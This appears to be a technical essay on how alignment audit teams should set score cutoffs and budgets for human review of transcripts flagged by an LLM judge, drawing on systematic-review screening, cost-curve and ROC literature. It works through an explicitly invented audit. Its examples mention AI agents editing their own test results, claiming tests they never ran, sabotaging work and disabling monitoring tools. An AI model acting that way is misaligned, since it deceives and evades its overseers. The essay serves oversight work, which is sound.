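Recent studies of language-model screening tend to report the recall they reached instead of setting a target beforehand. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, give enough detail to show how a team with a target would have fared. They took 1,131 records from a review of what people's gaze means in social situations. The lead reviewer, a team of four trained assistants and seven language-model runs each screened the whole set, and a record stayed in if the verdict was "include" or "unclear". Full-text reading later confirmed 316 eligible studies.

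The lead reviewer, the assistants and two runs of GPT-5.4 reached 82% to 83% recall while keeping 42% to 45% of the records. A run of Gemini 3.1 had the highest recall, 83.9%, but kept 56.7%. Most of these would have met the lawyers' 80% target, and none would have come near 95%. These recall figures may be too high, since nobody checked the full text of records that every workflow feeding the review had rejected.

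A team that missed its recall target with this setup could not lower a cutoff, because the models returned categories instead of scores. But it could run the model again and keep every record that either run kept. The two GPT-5.4 runs used the same instructions but disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. Combining the runs this way would have raised recall to about 87%, with at most about 50 more records to read than a single run. An audit team can do the same by running its judge more than once and using each item's highest score.

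True cases made up at least 28% of that set. The larger review in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) comes closest to an audit's base rate, with 71 eligible studies among 7,741 abstracts. In that review, most models rejected irrelevant abstracts well but struggled to find the eligible ones. Training on the task may help. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% recall with a false positive rate of about 14% for a small model fine-tuned on human ratings from one review. The invented judge does somewhat better, with 95% recall at about the same false positive rate, so the review hours listed for it below are if anything too low.

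### What each extra case costs

In the invented audit, the price runs from 133 hours for 75% recall to 1,667 for 99%. The steps between cutoffs show how quickly the price of one more case rises:

| Cutoff lowered (invented audit) | Extra readings | Extra hours | Extra true cases | Hours per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 8 | 100 | 33 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 8 to 7 | 200 | 67 | 30 | 2.2 |
| 7 to 6 | 264 | 88 | 24 | 3.7 |
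| 6 to 5 | 936 | 312 | 16 | 19.5 |
| 5 to 3 | 3,400 | 1,133 | 8 | 142 |
| 3 to 1 | 5,000 | 1,667 | 2 | 833 |

The last column is the reading time per transcript divided by the marginal precision. At a score of 7, 15% of transcripts are true cases, so a reviewer reads an average of 6.7 transcripts, which takes 2.2 hours, to find one. Finding a true case takes longer as the cutoff falls because each lower score holds fewer true cases and many more harmless transcripts. A decent judge gives most true cases higher scores and gives low scores to the harmless transcripts that make up most of an audit. Between scores of 7 and 5, the true cases fall from 30 to 16 while the harmless transcripts rise from 170 to 920, so most of the increase in reading time per true case comes from the harmless transcripts.

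The average review time per true case obscures how much longer the last cases take to find. At a cutoff of 5, the team spends 2.8 hours per true case overall, but the last step to that cutoff takes 19.5 hours for each of the 16 true cases it adds. If only 20 of the 10,000 transcripts were true cases, the same step would take almost 200 hours per true case.

The two professions' conventions therefore require very different amounts of review time. If the team reads a random part of the 6s to reach exactly 80% recall, it needs 170 hours. For 95%, it needs more than three times as many. I expect few audit teams to have a reason to choose one figure over the other, and the rule doesn't provide one, because the target is an input to it, just as the hours are an input to the capacity rule.

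### How long a transcript takes to read

All these hour estimates assume 20 minutes per transcript, and there seems to be no published figure for how long audit transcripts take to read. The closest figures are for abstracts. *Using text mining for study identification in systematic reviews* says an experienced reviewer can judge one in 30 seconds to several minutes, and the time savings in *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening* work out to half a minute per record. At half a minute each, 1,600 flags take 13 hours to read instead of 533, which helps explain why medical reviewers can aim for 95% recall.

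Transcripts are much longer than a reviewer can read in twenty minutes. If a token is three-quarters of a word and a reviewer reads 240 words a minute, twenty minutes covers about 6,400 tokens, while a 30,000-token transcript takes 94 minutes to read in full. At that length, reading all 664 transcripts flagged at a cutoff of 6 would take over 1,000 hours.

Reviewers can avoid most of this reading by starting from the judge's summary and the messages it cites. If that takes five minutes and one flag in six still needs a full reading, reviewing a 30,000-token transcript takes about 21 minutes on average. The invented figure of 20 minutes is plausible for long transcripts, but only if reviewers can settle most flags without a full reading. If they could settle all of them that way, the same 664 flags would take 55 hours.

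Reading only the message the judge cites probably lowers recall somewhat. Suppose a judge flags a transcript for a rude message but misses the line where the agent edits its own test results. A reviewer who opens only the cited message will see mild rudeness and pass the transcript.

Harmless and harmful transcripts also take different amounts of time to read. Yang and colleagues expect irrelevant legal documents to be quick to dismiss, sometimes from the subject line of an email, and relevant ones to need a full reading. I'd guess the reverse is true for some behaviours in an audit. One message can confirm a blatant lie, but clearing an agent of subtle sabotage may mean checking everything it did. If a true case takes 10 minutes and a harmless one takes 30, review in the invented audit takes 60 hours at a cutoff of 8 and 737 at a cutoff of 5, compared with 67 and 533 before.

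### What reviewers miss

The table also assumes that a reviewer recognises every true case on reading it. In practice,

final recall = judge's recall × reviewers' recall on the flags

If reviewers recognise 90% of the true cases they review, a cutoff of 6 gives a final recall of 78% instead of 87%, and no cutoff gives more than 90%. To reach a final recall of 80%, the team needs the judge's recall to be 89%, which raises the review time from 170 hours to 295.

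Reviewers' performance varies widely, even on abstracts. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* collects earlier tests in which individual reviewers, some of them students, found between 47% and 90% of eligible studies, while pairs found an estimated 99% to 100%. Among the reviews in *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening*, a single reviewer found all of the included records on concussion and 89% of those on activity in pregnancy.

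Having a second person read every flag catches more but doubles the hours at a given cutoff. If two readers each recognise 90% and make independent mistakes, together they catch 99%, and a final recall of 80% takes about 350 hours. One reader can reach the same recall in 295 hours by reading further down the list. If readers recognise only 70%, one reader can't reach 80% recall at any cutoff, but two can in about 510 hours.

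Reviewers may also miss a larger share of true cases as those cases become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people searching images perform poorly when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in later laboratory work, untrained observers have missed 40% or more of targets that appeared in at most a tenth of the images. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in a mobile-style luggage-screening task with 78 forbidden items spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

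The most convincing evidence comes from professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 in one session, where half showed cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the normal workflow and 12% in the session.

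Researchers disagree about the cause. In other experiments, observers who were allowed to correct their last answer caught their own mistakes, which suggests that many laboratory misses are hasty button presses. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a transcript has time to correct those. But *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, and a reviewer's attention seems likely to drift often during long hours of reading harmless transcripts. Nobody appears to have tested the effect on transcript reviewers, so its size in an audit is a guess.

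If reviewers here also miss a larger share of true cases when those cases are rarer, the effect is worst at high recall targets. Lowering the cutoff from 6 to 5 cuts the share of true cases in the pile from 26% to 12%. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the true cases in the pile at a cutoff of 6. If they recognise less than 82% at a cutoff of 5, the team works 312 extra hours and finds fewer true cases.

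A team with a recall target reads every flagged transcript anyway, so it can shuffle them first. If it read from the highest score down at a cutoff of 5, only 1.7% of the last 936 transcripts would be true cases.

The other precaution is to mix in transcripts already known to be true cases and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding known targets with feedback, either scattered or in a block, helped the students find more of the rare ones without noticeably raising false alarms. The gain was largely confined to targets that resembled the planted ones, so planting crude reward hacks would do little to help reviewers find subtle sabotage. Planted cases also give a rough estimate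 of reviewers' recall. Reviewing fifty of them takes 17 hours and would estimate a true recall of 90% to within about eight percentage points.

### A second judge before the reviewers

A team can cut its reading by having another model check the flags first. Researchers used Petri to test seven models against Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long document describing how the model should behave. They split the constitution into 205 rules and had Petri try to make each model break them. They flagged any transcript that scored 5 or more on at least one of several dimensions. Instances of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then read each flagged transcript alongside the constitution and labeled it confirmed, borderline or a false positive. Only the borderline transcripts went to another round, which had to end in a yes or no.

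The published record of these rounds lists 153 flags across the seven models. The first round confirmed 67, dismissed 29 and left 57 borderline. The second round confirmed 32 of the borderline flags and dismissed the other 25. If people read only the confirmed cases, they would have 99 transcripts to read instead of 153, about a third fewer. The results table for the same test gives larger totals, 310 flags and 129 confirmed violations, which would mean nearly three-fifths fewer.

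The researchers spot-checked transcripts, including some below the flagging threshold, but did not publish an error rate for the filter, so the number of real violations among the dismissed flags is unknown. All the checking models came from Anthropic, and if they misread the constitution in the same way, the second reading will repeat the first one's mistakes.

Any true case that the filter dismisses is a miss, so its recall multiplies with that of the other stages. Suppose that a second judge in the invented audit keeps 90% of true flags and 30% of false ones. At a cutoff of 6, reviewers get 304 transcripts instead of 664, and review time drops from 221 hours to 101. Recall drops from 87% to 78%, and to 70% if reviewers also miss a tenth of the true cases they read. Adding the filter is still better than raising the cutoff to 7, which takes 133 hours and gives 75% recall before reviewer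 error. But because the filter keeps only 90% of true flags, no cutoff can reach a 95% recall target.

The team can reduce the loss by sending every transcript scoring 8 or above straight to reviewers and filtering only those scoring 5, 6 or 7. Reviewers then read 662 transcripts, almost the same number as at an unfiltered cutoff of 6, and the judges' combined recall is 91.5% instead of 87%. The advantage shrinks if the second judge does worse on low-scoring true cases, which are likely to be the subtle ones, so the team should measure its error rate on those cases rather than on obvious ones.

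## Weighing the cost of a miss against the cost of a reading

The capacity rule starts from reviewers' hours and the recall rule from a recall target. Hours matter because reviewers could spend them on other work, and recall matters because missed cases do harm. Under the cost rule, which compares these directly, a reviewer reads a transcript if the expected loss from skipping it exceeds the cost of reading it.

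A team that follows this rule keeps reading as long as finding another true case takes less time than the case is worth, then stops. The other rules can make a team stop too late or too early. In the invented audit, a true case is worth four hours of review. To reach a 95% recall target, reviewers have to read the transcripts scoring 5, where each true case takes 19.5 hours to find. With a quota of 300 readings, they stop among the transcripts scoring 7, where the next true case would take 2.2 hours to find.

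### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a transcript is a true case, c the cost of reading it and m the cost of missing a true case. Both costs need the same unit, but it doesn't have to be money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives. Reviewer hours are convenient for an audit. A team that sets m at four hours would give up to four hours of review time to avoid a miss.

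Reading costs c whether or not the transcript turns out to be a true case. Skipping costs m if it is one and nothing otherwise, an average of p × m. The team should therefore read when

p × m > c, or equivalently p > c/m

This is a special case of Elkan's formula, which allows a different cost for each of the four outcomes:

threshold = (false flag − true pass) / (false flag − true pass + miss − true flag)

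A flag costs c whether or not the transcript is harmful, a miss costs m, and a true pass, meaning a harmless transcript that nobody reads, costs 0. The threshold is therefore (c − 0) / (c − 0 + m − c) = c/m.

If a reading takes a third of an hour and a miss costs four hours, the threshold is 0.083. Of the invented transcripts scoring 6, 9.1% are true cases, so skipping one costs an average of 22 minutes and reading it costs 20. At a score of 5, only 1.7% are true cases, and skipping one costs four minutes. The best cutoff is therefore 6, and adding up the costs for the whole audit confirms it:

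| Cutoff (invented audit) | Hours of reading | True cases missed | Cost of misses at 4 hours each | Total cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 0 | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| ≥9 | 33 | 120 | 480 | 513 |
| ≥8 | 67 | 80 | 320 | 387 |
| ≥7 | 133 | 50 | 200 | 333 |
| ≥6 | 221 | 26 | 104 | 325 |
| ≥5 | 533 | 10 | 40 | 573 |
| ≥3 | 1,667 | 2 | 8 | 1,675 |

A cutoff of 6 beats 7 by only eight hours, so a small change in the assumptions can reverse their order. If reviewers recognise only 90% of the true cases they read, each reading is less likely to prevent a miss, and the threshold rises to c/(0.9 × m), or 9.3%. Items scored 6 then fall just below the threshold, which makes 7 the best cutoff. A cutoff of 5 is much worse than either.

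The rule applies to the precision among transcripts at each score, not the overall precision among all transcripts selected for review. At a cutoff of 5, overall precision is 12%, well above the required 8.3%, but the transcripts scoring exactly 5 take 312 hours to read and prevent misses worth only 64 hours.

Another mistake is to count the time spent reading false flags but not true cases. This gives a threshold of c/(c + m), a common simplification that is correct only if m already excludes the reading time. At four hours per miss the difference is small (7.7% instead of 8.3%), but it grows as m shrinks. At 40 minutes per miss, the correct threshold is 50% and the simplified one is 33%. A team using the simplified threshold would read the items scored 8, spending 33 hours to prevent 27 hours' worth of misses.

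Elkan found a related error in the costs published with a well-known set of German loan applications. Refusing an applicant who would have repaid is assigned a cost of 1, and refusing one who would have defaulted a cost of 0, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. Suppose the bank accepts one applicant who repays and one who defaults, and refuses one of each. It gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. Four good loans would gain it 4, a difference of 8, but the difference under the published costs is only 6. The error distorts the totals without changing which loans to refuse, since under either set of costs the bank should refuse when the chance of default exceeds one in six. In an audit, counting reading time for false flags but not for true ones does change the cutoff.

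The threshold also depends on the transcript's length, because c is the time it takes to read. If a miss counts as four hours of reading, a ten-minute transcript is worth opening when p is at least 4.2%, and a 90-minute transcript when p is at least 37.5%. The rule assumes that the team knows p at each score, which requires calibrated scores or enough labelled transcripts to estimate it.

### The price that a budget implies

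If each miss counts as four hours lost, the cost rule requires 221 hours of reading, but the invented team has 100. Within that limit, the capacity rule gives the lowest total of reading hours and hours lost to misses. Under this rule, the team stops partway through the transcripts scored 7, of which 15% are true cases. One more hour of reading would cover three of these transcripts and find 0.45 true cases on average, worth 1.8 hours to this team.

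The calculation also works in reverse. The team can ask what a miss would have to cost for this to be the right place to stop:

implied price of a miss = c / marginal precision = (1/3) / 0.15 = 2.2 hours

By stopping there, the team acts as though a miss costs 2.2 hours. If it believes that a miss costs more, it should ask for more hours, and if it believes less, it is reading too much. Repeating the calculation at every score gives the range of prices over which each cutoff is cheapest:

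| Cost of a miss | Best cutoff (invented audit) | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 minutes | Read nothing | 0 |
| 25 to 50 minutes | ≥9 | 33 |
| 50 minutes to 2.2 hours | ≥8 | 67 |
| 2.2 to 3.7 hours | ≥7 | 133 |
| 3.7 to 19.5 hours | ≥6 | 221 |
| 19.5 to 142 hours | ≥5 | 533 |
| 142 to 833 hours | ≥3 | 1,667 |
| Over 833 hours | Read everything | 3,333 |

If a budget ends exactly between two scores, it implies a range for how many hours of review it is worth spending to find one more case, not a single value. The ends of that range are the hours per extra case at the two neighboring steps under the recall rule. For example, a budget of 400 readings covers all the 7s and none of the 6s, which makes sense if finding one more case is worth between 2.2 and 3.7 hours.

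A real team can only estimate its marginal precision. After 100 readings at a score of 7, the estimate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so avoiding one more miss could take anywhere from 1.5 to 4.2 hours of reading. That range is too wide to show that a team valuing a miss at four hours has too small a budget, though it would be enough to show this for a team valuing a miss at 20 hours.

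A fixed quota also treats misses inconsistently across audits. Suppose reviewers read 300 of 10,000 transcripts. If 20 of the 10,000 are true cases, the marginal precision is about 1%, and finding one more case takes 34 hours of review on average. If 1,000 are true cases, the marginal precision is 96%, and finding one more takes 21 minutes. A developer that gives every audit the same 100 hours therefore acts as if avoiding a miss is worth about a hundred times as much review time in the first audit as in the second.

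Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem*, use almost the same idea to train a classifier. They raise the penalty for a false alarm step by step, retraining each time, until the threshold that minimises the total penalty also fits the budget. The hypothetical team could do the equivalent by counting each 20-minute reading as 36 minutes. With a miss counted as four hours, this raises the threshold from 8.3% to 15%.

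### Cost curves

The price table above holds for only one base rate. Drummond and Holte (2006), in *Cost Curves*, describe a chart that covers every combination of base rate and costs. Its horizontal axis measures how much of the possible harm comes from misses. With π as the base rate,

x = π × (m − c) / [π × (m − c) + (1 − π) × c]

Drummond and Holte measure the extra cost of a wrong decision over the right one. The right decision on a true case already costs c, so a miss counts as m − c. The value of x is close to 0 when true cases are rare or a miss adds little cost, and close to 1 when misses account for nearly all the potential cost. In the invented audit, x is 0.18 when a miss costs four hours.

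The vertical axis is the extra cost of all errors as a share of the worst possible result, which would be to miss every true case and read every harmless transcript:

y = x × (1 − recall) + (1 − x) × false positive rate

For a given cutoff, recall and the false positive rate are fixed numbers, so y changes at a constant rate as x grows and the cutoff appears as a straight line. The line starts at the false positive rate on the left edge and ends at the share of true cases missed on the right edge. Three cutoffs from the invented audit look like this:

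| Cutoff (invented audit) | Height at x = 0 | Height at x = 0.18 | Height at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥7 | 0.026 | 0.067 | 0.25 |
| ≥6 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.13 |
| ≥5 | 0.144 | 0.127 | 0.05 |

The best cutoff at any x is the one with the lowest line. The lines for 7 and 6 cross at x = 0.17, and those for 6 and 5 cross at x = 0.54, so 6 is the best choice between those points. The lowest pieces of all the lines form what Drummond and Holte call the lower envelope, which shows the best the judge can do at each x. At a base rate of 2%, the crossings correspond to valuing a miss at 3.7 and 19.5 hours, the same boundaries as in the price table.

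If the base rate changes but the judge's error rates do not, the lines stay where they are and only x moves. A single chart therefore covers the clean audit, the original one and the bad one. With a miss at four hours and no limit on the budget, the cheapest cutoffs are:

| True cases (invented audits) | x | Best cutoff | Readings | Hours | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | ≥9 | 28 | 9 | 40% |
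| 200 | 0.18 | ≥6 | 664 | 221 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | ≥5 | 2,245 | 748 | 95% |

The cost rule moves hours towards the audits with the most misbehaviour much more strongly than a recall target does, but it leaves 12 of the 20 true cases in the clean audit unread. This result relies on an assumption, stated by Drummond and Holte, that costs add up, so a miss costs the same however many cases the team has already found. This assumption often fails in audits. If a team wants to know whether a model ever sabotages its work, the first confirmed case is worth far more than the two-hundredth. A team that expects few cases should therefore assign a higher cost to a miss. At 40 hours per miss, the best cutoff in the clean audit is 6 again.

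ROC and precision–recall curves are more familiar than cost curves and contain the same error rates, but they make costs harder to compare. An ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, with one point for each cutoff, and costs appear only as slopes. At four hours per miss, points of equal cost lie on lines with a slope of 4.5. The ROC curve's slope is 4.9 between the cutoffs of 7 and 6, and 0.85 between 6 and 5. Because 4.5 falls between those two slopes, the cutoff of 6 has the lowest cost. Few people could see this on the plot, or see that 6 is only trivially better than 7. On a cost curve, the vertical gap between two lines is the difference in cost. A precision–recall curve shows the overall precision of the pile, but the rule needs the marginal precision.

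Cost curves also show when a judge isn't worth using. Reading nothing is the diagonal from 0 up to 1, and reading everything is the diagonal from 1 down to 0. A judge helps only where its lowest line is below both. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published experiment on classifying sonar signals, which had compared methods at four cost ratios. At the two most extreme ratios, 5:1 and 10:1, giving every signal the same label had a lower cost than using any of the classifiers they reproduced. The invented judge is worth using at a base rate of 2% as long as a miss costs between 25 minutes and 833 hours.

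In another sonar example, Drummond and Holte used the threshold formula to set a classifier's threshold from the costs, then compared it with the threshold that had performed best at those costs. The formula's threshold did worse almost everywhere, and towards both ends of the chart it did worse than giving every case the same label. The classifier's stated probabilities were evidently not accurate enough for the formula. A team should therefore choose its cutoff from measured error rates. It also needs fresh labelled transcripts to estimate the chosen cutoff's cost, because the cutoff that looks best on one sample probably does so partly by chance.

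### Drawing the budget on an ROC curve

A limit on readings fits badly on a cost curve, and Drummond and Holte concede that ROC curves are much better for it. If the team can read W transcripts, and the audit contains P true cases and N harmless transcripts, the limit is

recall = W/P − (N/P) × false positive rate

For the invented audit, this gives recall = 1.5 − 49 × false positive rate. On an ROC plot, this is a line that slopes steeply down to the right, and only points on it or to its left fit within the team's review time. On a cost curve, the same limit is a single point at x = −0.02, which is outside the chart's range.

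The capacity line limits the false positive rate to 1.0% at full recall and 3.1% at zero recall, so about 98% of the ROC plot is out of reach. The judge's curve crosses the line between the cutoffs of 8 and 7, at the 67.5% recall that the capacity rule achieved. If 1,000 of the transcripts were true cases, the line would meet the recall axis at 30%, because even with a perfect judge the team could find at most 300 of them in 300 readings.

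*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2026) describes the same region for a clinic that can admit only so many patients, and places the best operating point where the curve meets the capacity line. That is correct if the team would read more if it could, as the invented team would when a miss counts as four hours. If a miss counts as only one hour, the best cutoff is 8, which takes 67 hours, less than the team has, because reading up to the capacity line would add more hours than it saved.

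Shifman Abukasis and colleagues give an example in which a hospital has 100 test kits for 1,000 people, 100 of whom are infected. Missing an infected person costs $19, and a false alarm costs $1. One model selects 80 people, 60 of them infected, at a total cost of $780. Using the other 20 kits on people the model had not selected would raise the total to $782.60, so leaving them unused is slightly cheaper.

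The example also shows why a team should compare judges at its actual budget. A second model selects 200 people, including 80 of the infected. With enough kits for everyone it selects, its errors cost only $500, making it the better model. But it gives all 200 the same score, so with 100 kits the hospital has to choose among them at random. The hospital then finds about 40 infected people, and the cost rises to $1,200.

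### Comparing judges when the costs are uncertain

In *Partial VOROS*, Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2026) combine the capacity line with a minimum precision and a range of possible costs. They developed their measure for hospital alarms, which staff may start to ignore if too many are false. In a survey they cite, critical care physicians in South Korea typically wanted a precision of at least 28.5%. On an ROC plot, a minimum precision is a line rising from the origin, and only points on or above the line meet the minimum. In the invented audit, a minimum of 28.5% rules out the cutoff of 6, where precision is 26%, and the budget rules out reading all the 7s.

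The two lines enclose a triangular or four-sided region of acceptable results. For each possible ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss, Ratigan and colleagues find the classifier's acceptable threshold with the lowest cost and measure the share of the region that has a higher cost. They average this share over the cost ratios that users consider plausible. The result, partial VOROS (short for "volume over the ROC surface"), runs from 0 for a system that never raises an alarm to 1 for the best possible system.

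Ratigan and colleagues first applied their method to published results for 362,926 patient stays at seven Connecticut hospitals, where 4.6% of patients died or went to intensive care within 24 hours. An earlier analysis had concluded that a warning score called NEWS outperformed two others, NEWS2 and the Rothman Index. Ratigan and colleagues found that the ranking depended on how many cases staff could respond to and the minimum precision they required. NEWS was best when staff could respond to alarms for more than 5% of cases. Below that, NEWS2 was best when the minimum precision was high, and the Rothman Index was best when it was lower. An audit team that can read 3% of its transcripts is also below 5%, where NEWS was not the best score despite winning the earlier overall comparison.

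They also tested whether the measure helps to choose a model. On two sets of intensive care records, MIMIC-IV and eICU, they trained more than 140 classifiers to predict deaths in hospital. They picked one by each of four measures and compared the costs on new patients, as a share of the worst possible cost:

| Measure used to pick the classifier | MIMIC-IV, loose limits | MIMIC-IV, tight limits | eICU, loose limits | eICU, tight limits |
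|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial VOROS (costs and limits) | 0.261 | 0.538 | 0.319 | 0.707 |
| VOROS (costs only) | 0.261 | 0.640 | 0.319 | 0.772 |
| Recall within the limits | 0.302 | 0.538 | 0.336 | 0.707 |
| Partial area under the ROC curve within the limits | 0.303 | 0.538 | 0.336 | 0.707 |

The loose limits allowed alarms for up to half of all patients, required at least 15% precision, and counted a miss as six to nine times as bad as a false alarm. The tight limits allowed alarms for up to a tenth of patients, required at least 50% precision, and counted a miss as 20 to 40 times as bad. Ratigan and colleagues write that partial VOROS beat all three alternatives on MIMIC-IV under the loose limits, but to three decimals it tied with the measure that ignores limits. Partial VOROS only matched the best alternative in every column. Its advantage is that every other measure led to a bad choice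 under one set of limits.

Recall within the budget, the simplest option, did as well as partial VOROS under the tight limits. Most audit teams work under tight limits, so those with one fixed budget probably lose little by comparing judges on recall alone. The comparison is also less clear on eICU, because the classifiers that did best under the tight limits had met those limits on the data used to choose them but fell slightly short on new patients, with a precision of 0.44 in one case instead of 0.5. Ratigan and colleagues suggest setting limits a little stricter than necessary, so a team with 100 hours could plan for 90.

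Partial VOROS lets the threshold change with every cost ratio, so it measures how useful a judge would be to a team that finds out its costs later. It does not give a team that has to start reading now the single cutoff it needs. To choose that cutoff, the team has to account for its uncertainty about m.

### When nobody knows what a miss costs

The main objection to the cost rule is that nobody knows m. Sameni says the real-world costs of errors are difficult to quantify precisely, and Ratigan and colleagues expect it would be hard to get the numbers from non-technical stakeholders. Hospitals have some economic estimates, such as the ratio of 20 to 40 in the experiment above, but no comparable figure seems to exist for a missed case in an alignment audit. A team could guess m and calculate a cutoff to two decimal places, which would make the cutoff look more precise than the guess behind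 it.

A team often needs only a rough range for how many hours of review it would spend to avoid one miss. In the invented audit, the best cutoff is 6 for any value from 3.7 to 19.5 hours. The hospital ratio, if it applied to transcripts, would give about 7 to 14 hours, well inside that range. A team that can only say "more than half a day's work, less than two days'" can still set its cutoff. A range of two to four hours would be less helpful, because the best cutoff takes three different values within it.

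If the range covers several cutoffs, the team can assign rough probabilities to different values of m, an approach that Drummond and Holte credit to Adams and Hand. Total cost is the reading time plus m times the number of misses, so the team needs only the average of m to choose a single cutoff. This average can be much higher than the typical value. Suppose a miss has a 99% chance of costing four hours and a 1% chance of costing 5,000 because it lets a dangerous model through. The average is then 54 hours, and the best cutoff is 5 instead of 6. A team that quotes only the likely range would leave out the 1% case, which accounts for most of the average.

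A team also can't avoid estimating m by treating every position on a cost curve as equally likely. Equal weights still make a strong assumption about m, and that assumption changes with the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, the middle of the horizontal axis corresponds to a miss costing 16.7 hours, so equal weights imply even odds that a miss costs more than that. At a base rate of 0.2%, the middle corresponds to 167 hours.

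The other reply is to start from the budget and work out how much reviewer time it implies avoiding a miss is worth. A manager who can't put a number on a miss may still be able to say whether one more confirmed case would be worth 2.2 hours of a reviewer's time. But that judgment has to be made independently of the budget. If the team sets m to 2.2 hours because the budget implies it, the budget will always pass the cost rule, even if somebody copied it from last year's audit.

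Implied prices are most useful for comparing audits, because the comparison doesn't require a value for m. The audits with 20 and 1,000 true cases each have 100 hours of review. Moving ten hours from the first to the second gives up 30 readings at a marginal precision of 1%, which would find about 0.3 true cases, and adds 30 at 96%, which would find about 29. The move is an improvement unless a miss in the first audit costs at least about a hundred times as much as one in the second.

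## How much more a severe miss should count

The cutoffs so far treated all true cases as equally bad to miss, so missing an agent that overstates how well it tested its code counted as much as missing one that switches off a monitoring tool. A team can keep counting all cases equally, which is simple and finds the most cases. It can multiply each case by a severity weight, which is how many times worse it is to miss that kind of case than a reference case. Or it can read every transcript that might be severe before any others.

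With weights, the reading order follows

priority = probability of a true case × severity weight

A transcript with a 5% chance of being a true case and a weight of 20 has a priority of 1, so it goes ahead of a transcript with a 60% chance and a weight of 1, which has a priority of 0.6. If reviewers read a hundred transcripts of each kind, they would find 5 grave cases in the first group and 60 ordinary ones in the second. At this weight, the 5 grave cases count as much as 100 ordinary ones.

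Weighting requires accurate probabilities from the judge, whereas the capacity rule uses only the order of the scores. If the true chance of a grave case is 2% instead of 5%, its priority is 0.4 and the ordinary transcript should be reviewed first. The judge also has to report separately how likely the behaviour is and how bad it would be. A score of 8 for "concerning behaviour" could mean that the judge is nearly certain of something minor or suspects something terrible, and multiplying that score by a severity weight may count severity twice.

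### The three policies in the invented audit

Suppose the invented judge also marks which transcripts would be grave if its suspicion were right. It marks 1,000 of the 10,000, and 20 of the 200 true cases are grave. All these figures are invented:

| Score (invented audit) | Possibly grave transcripts | Grave true cases | Other transcripts | Other true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 10 | 6 | 90 | 74 |
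| 8 | 10 | 4 | 90 | 36 |
| 7 | 20 | 3 | 180 | 27 |
| 6 | 40 | 4 | 224 | 20 |
| 5 | 120 | 2 | 816 | 14 |
| 3–4 | 300 | 1 | 3,100 | 7 |
| 1–2 | 500 | 0 | 4,500 | 2 |

A team that reads 300 transcripts and counts all cases equally finds 135 cases on average, 11.5 of them grave. If it instead counts each grave case as much as 20 ordinary ones, it reads all the possibly grave transcripts scoring 6 or more, all the other transcripts scoring 8 or more, and 40 of the possibly grave ones scoring 5. It then finds an average of 17.7 grave cases and 110 ordinary ones, which is about six more grave cases and 13 or 14 fewer ordinary ones.

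If the team reads every possibly grave transcript first, it has no time left for the rest. It finds 19.3 grave cases and no ordinary ones. With a weight of 20 on grave misses, it would find 110 ordinary cases and fewer than two fewer grave ones.

This policy puts a 0.3% chance of sabotage ahead of an 82% chance of a lie. Someone might defend it by saying that no number of overstated test reports is as bad as one act of sabotage. That view is coherent for confirmed cases, but the team is choosing among suspicions. The policy does more harm when the judge marks transcripts as possibly grave more freely. If the judge had marked only the 80 transcripts scoring 6 or more, the team could have read them all and still had 220 readings left.

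Counting all misses equally makes most sense when the judge's severity ratings are poor, or when the team wants to know how common a behaviour is rather than how bad its worst instance was.

### Turning labels into numbers

Many rubrics grade severity as low, moderate or high. These labels rank cases but don't measure how much worse one level is than another. A team could assign the weights 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 10 and 100, and either set would keep the same order. With the first set, a 5% chance of a high-severity case has a priority of 0.15, below the 0.6 for a 60% chance of a low-severity case. With the second set, the first priority rises to 5 while the other stays at 0.6. A team that numbers the levels is therefore choosing weights, perhaps without realizing it.

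Nobody seems to have published severity weights for alignment audits, so a team has to ask its own people how many moderate misses would be as bad as one grave miss, preferably with a concrete example of each. Suppose one review misses a single transcript in which an agent disables monitoring, and another misses N transcripts in which agents claim to have run tests they never ran. At N = 2 most people will probably call the first review worse, and at N = 10,000 many will call the second worse. The team can raise the low number and lower the high one until the person hesitates, which gives a range such as 10 to 50. A person who says no N would be as bad wants all grave cases read first, and the team can show them how many more moderate cases would be missed as a result.

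The team needs to check the answers against each other. If someone says that a grave miss is as bad as 10 moderate ones and a moderate miss is as bad as 5 low ones, then a grave miss should be as bad as 50 low ones, and the team can ask them directly whether they agree. Counting a grave miss as 20 ordinary ones means that a transcript with a 3% chance of being a grave case is as worth reading as one with a 60% chance of being an ordinary case. If the person who chose 20 would much rather read one of those two transcripts, 20 is the wrong weight for them.

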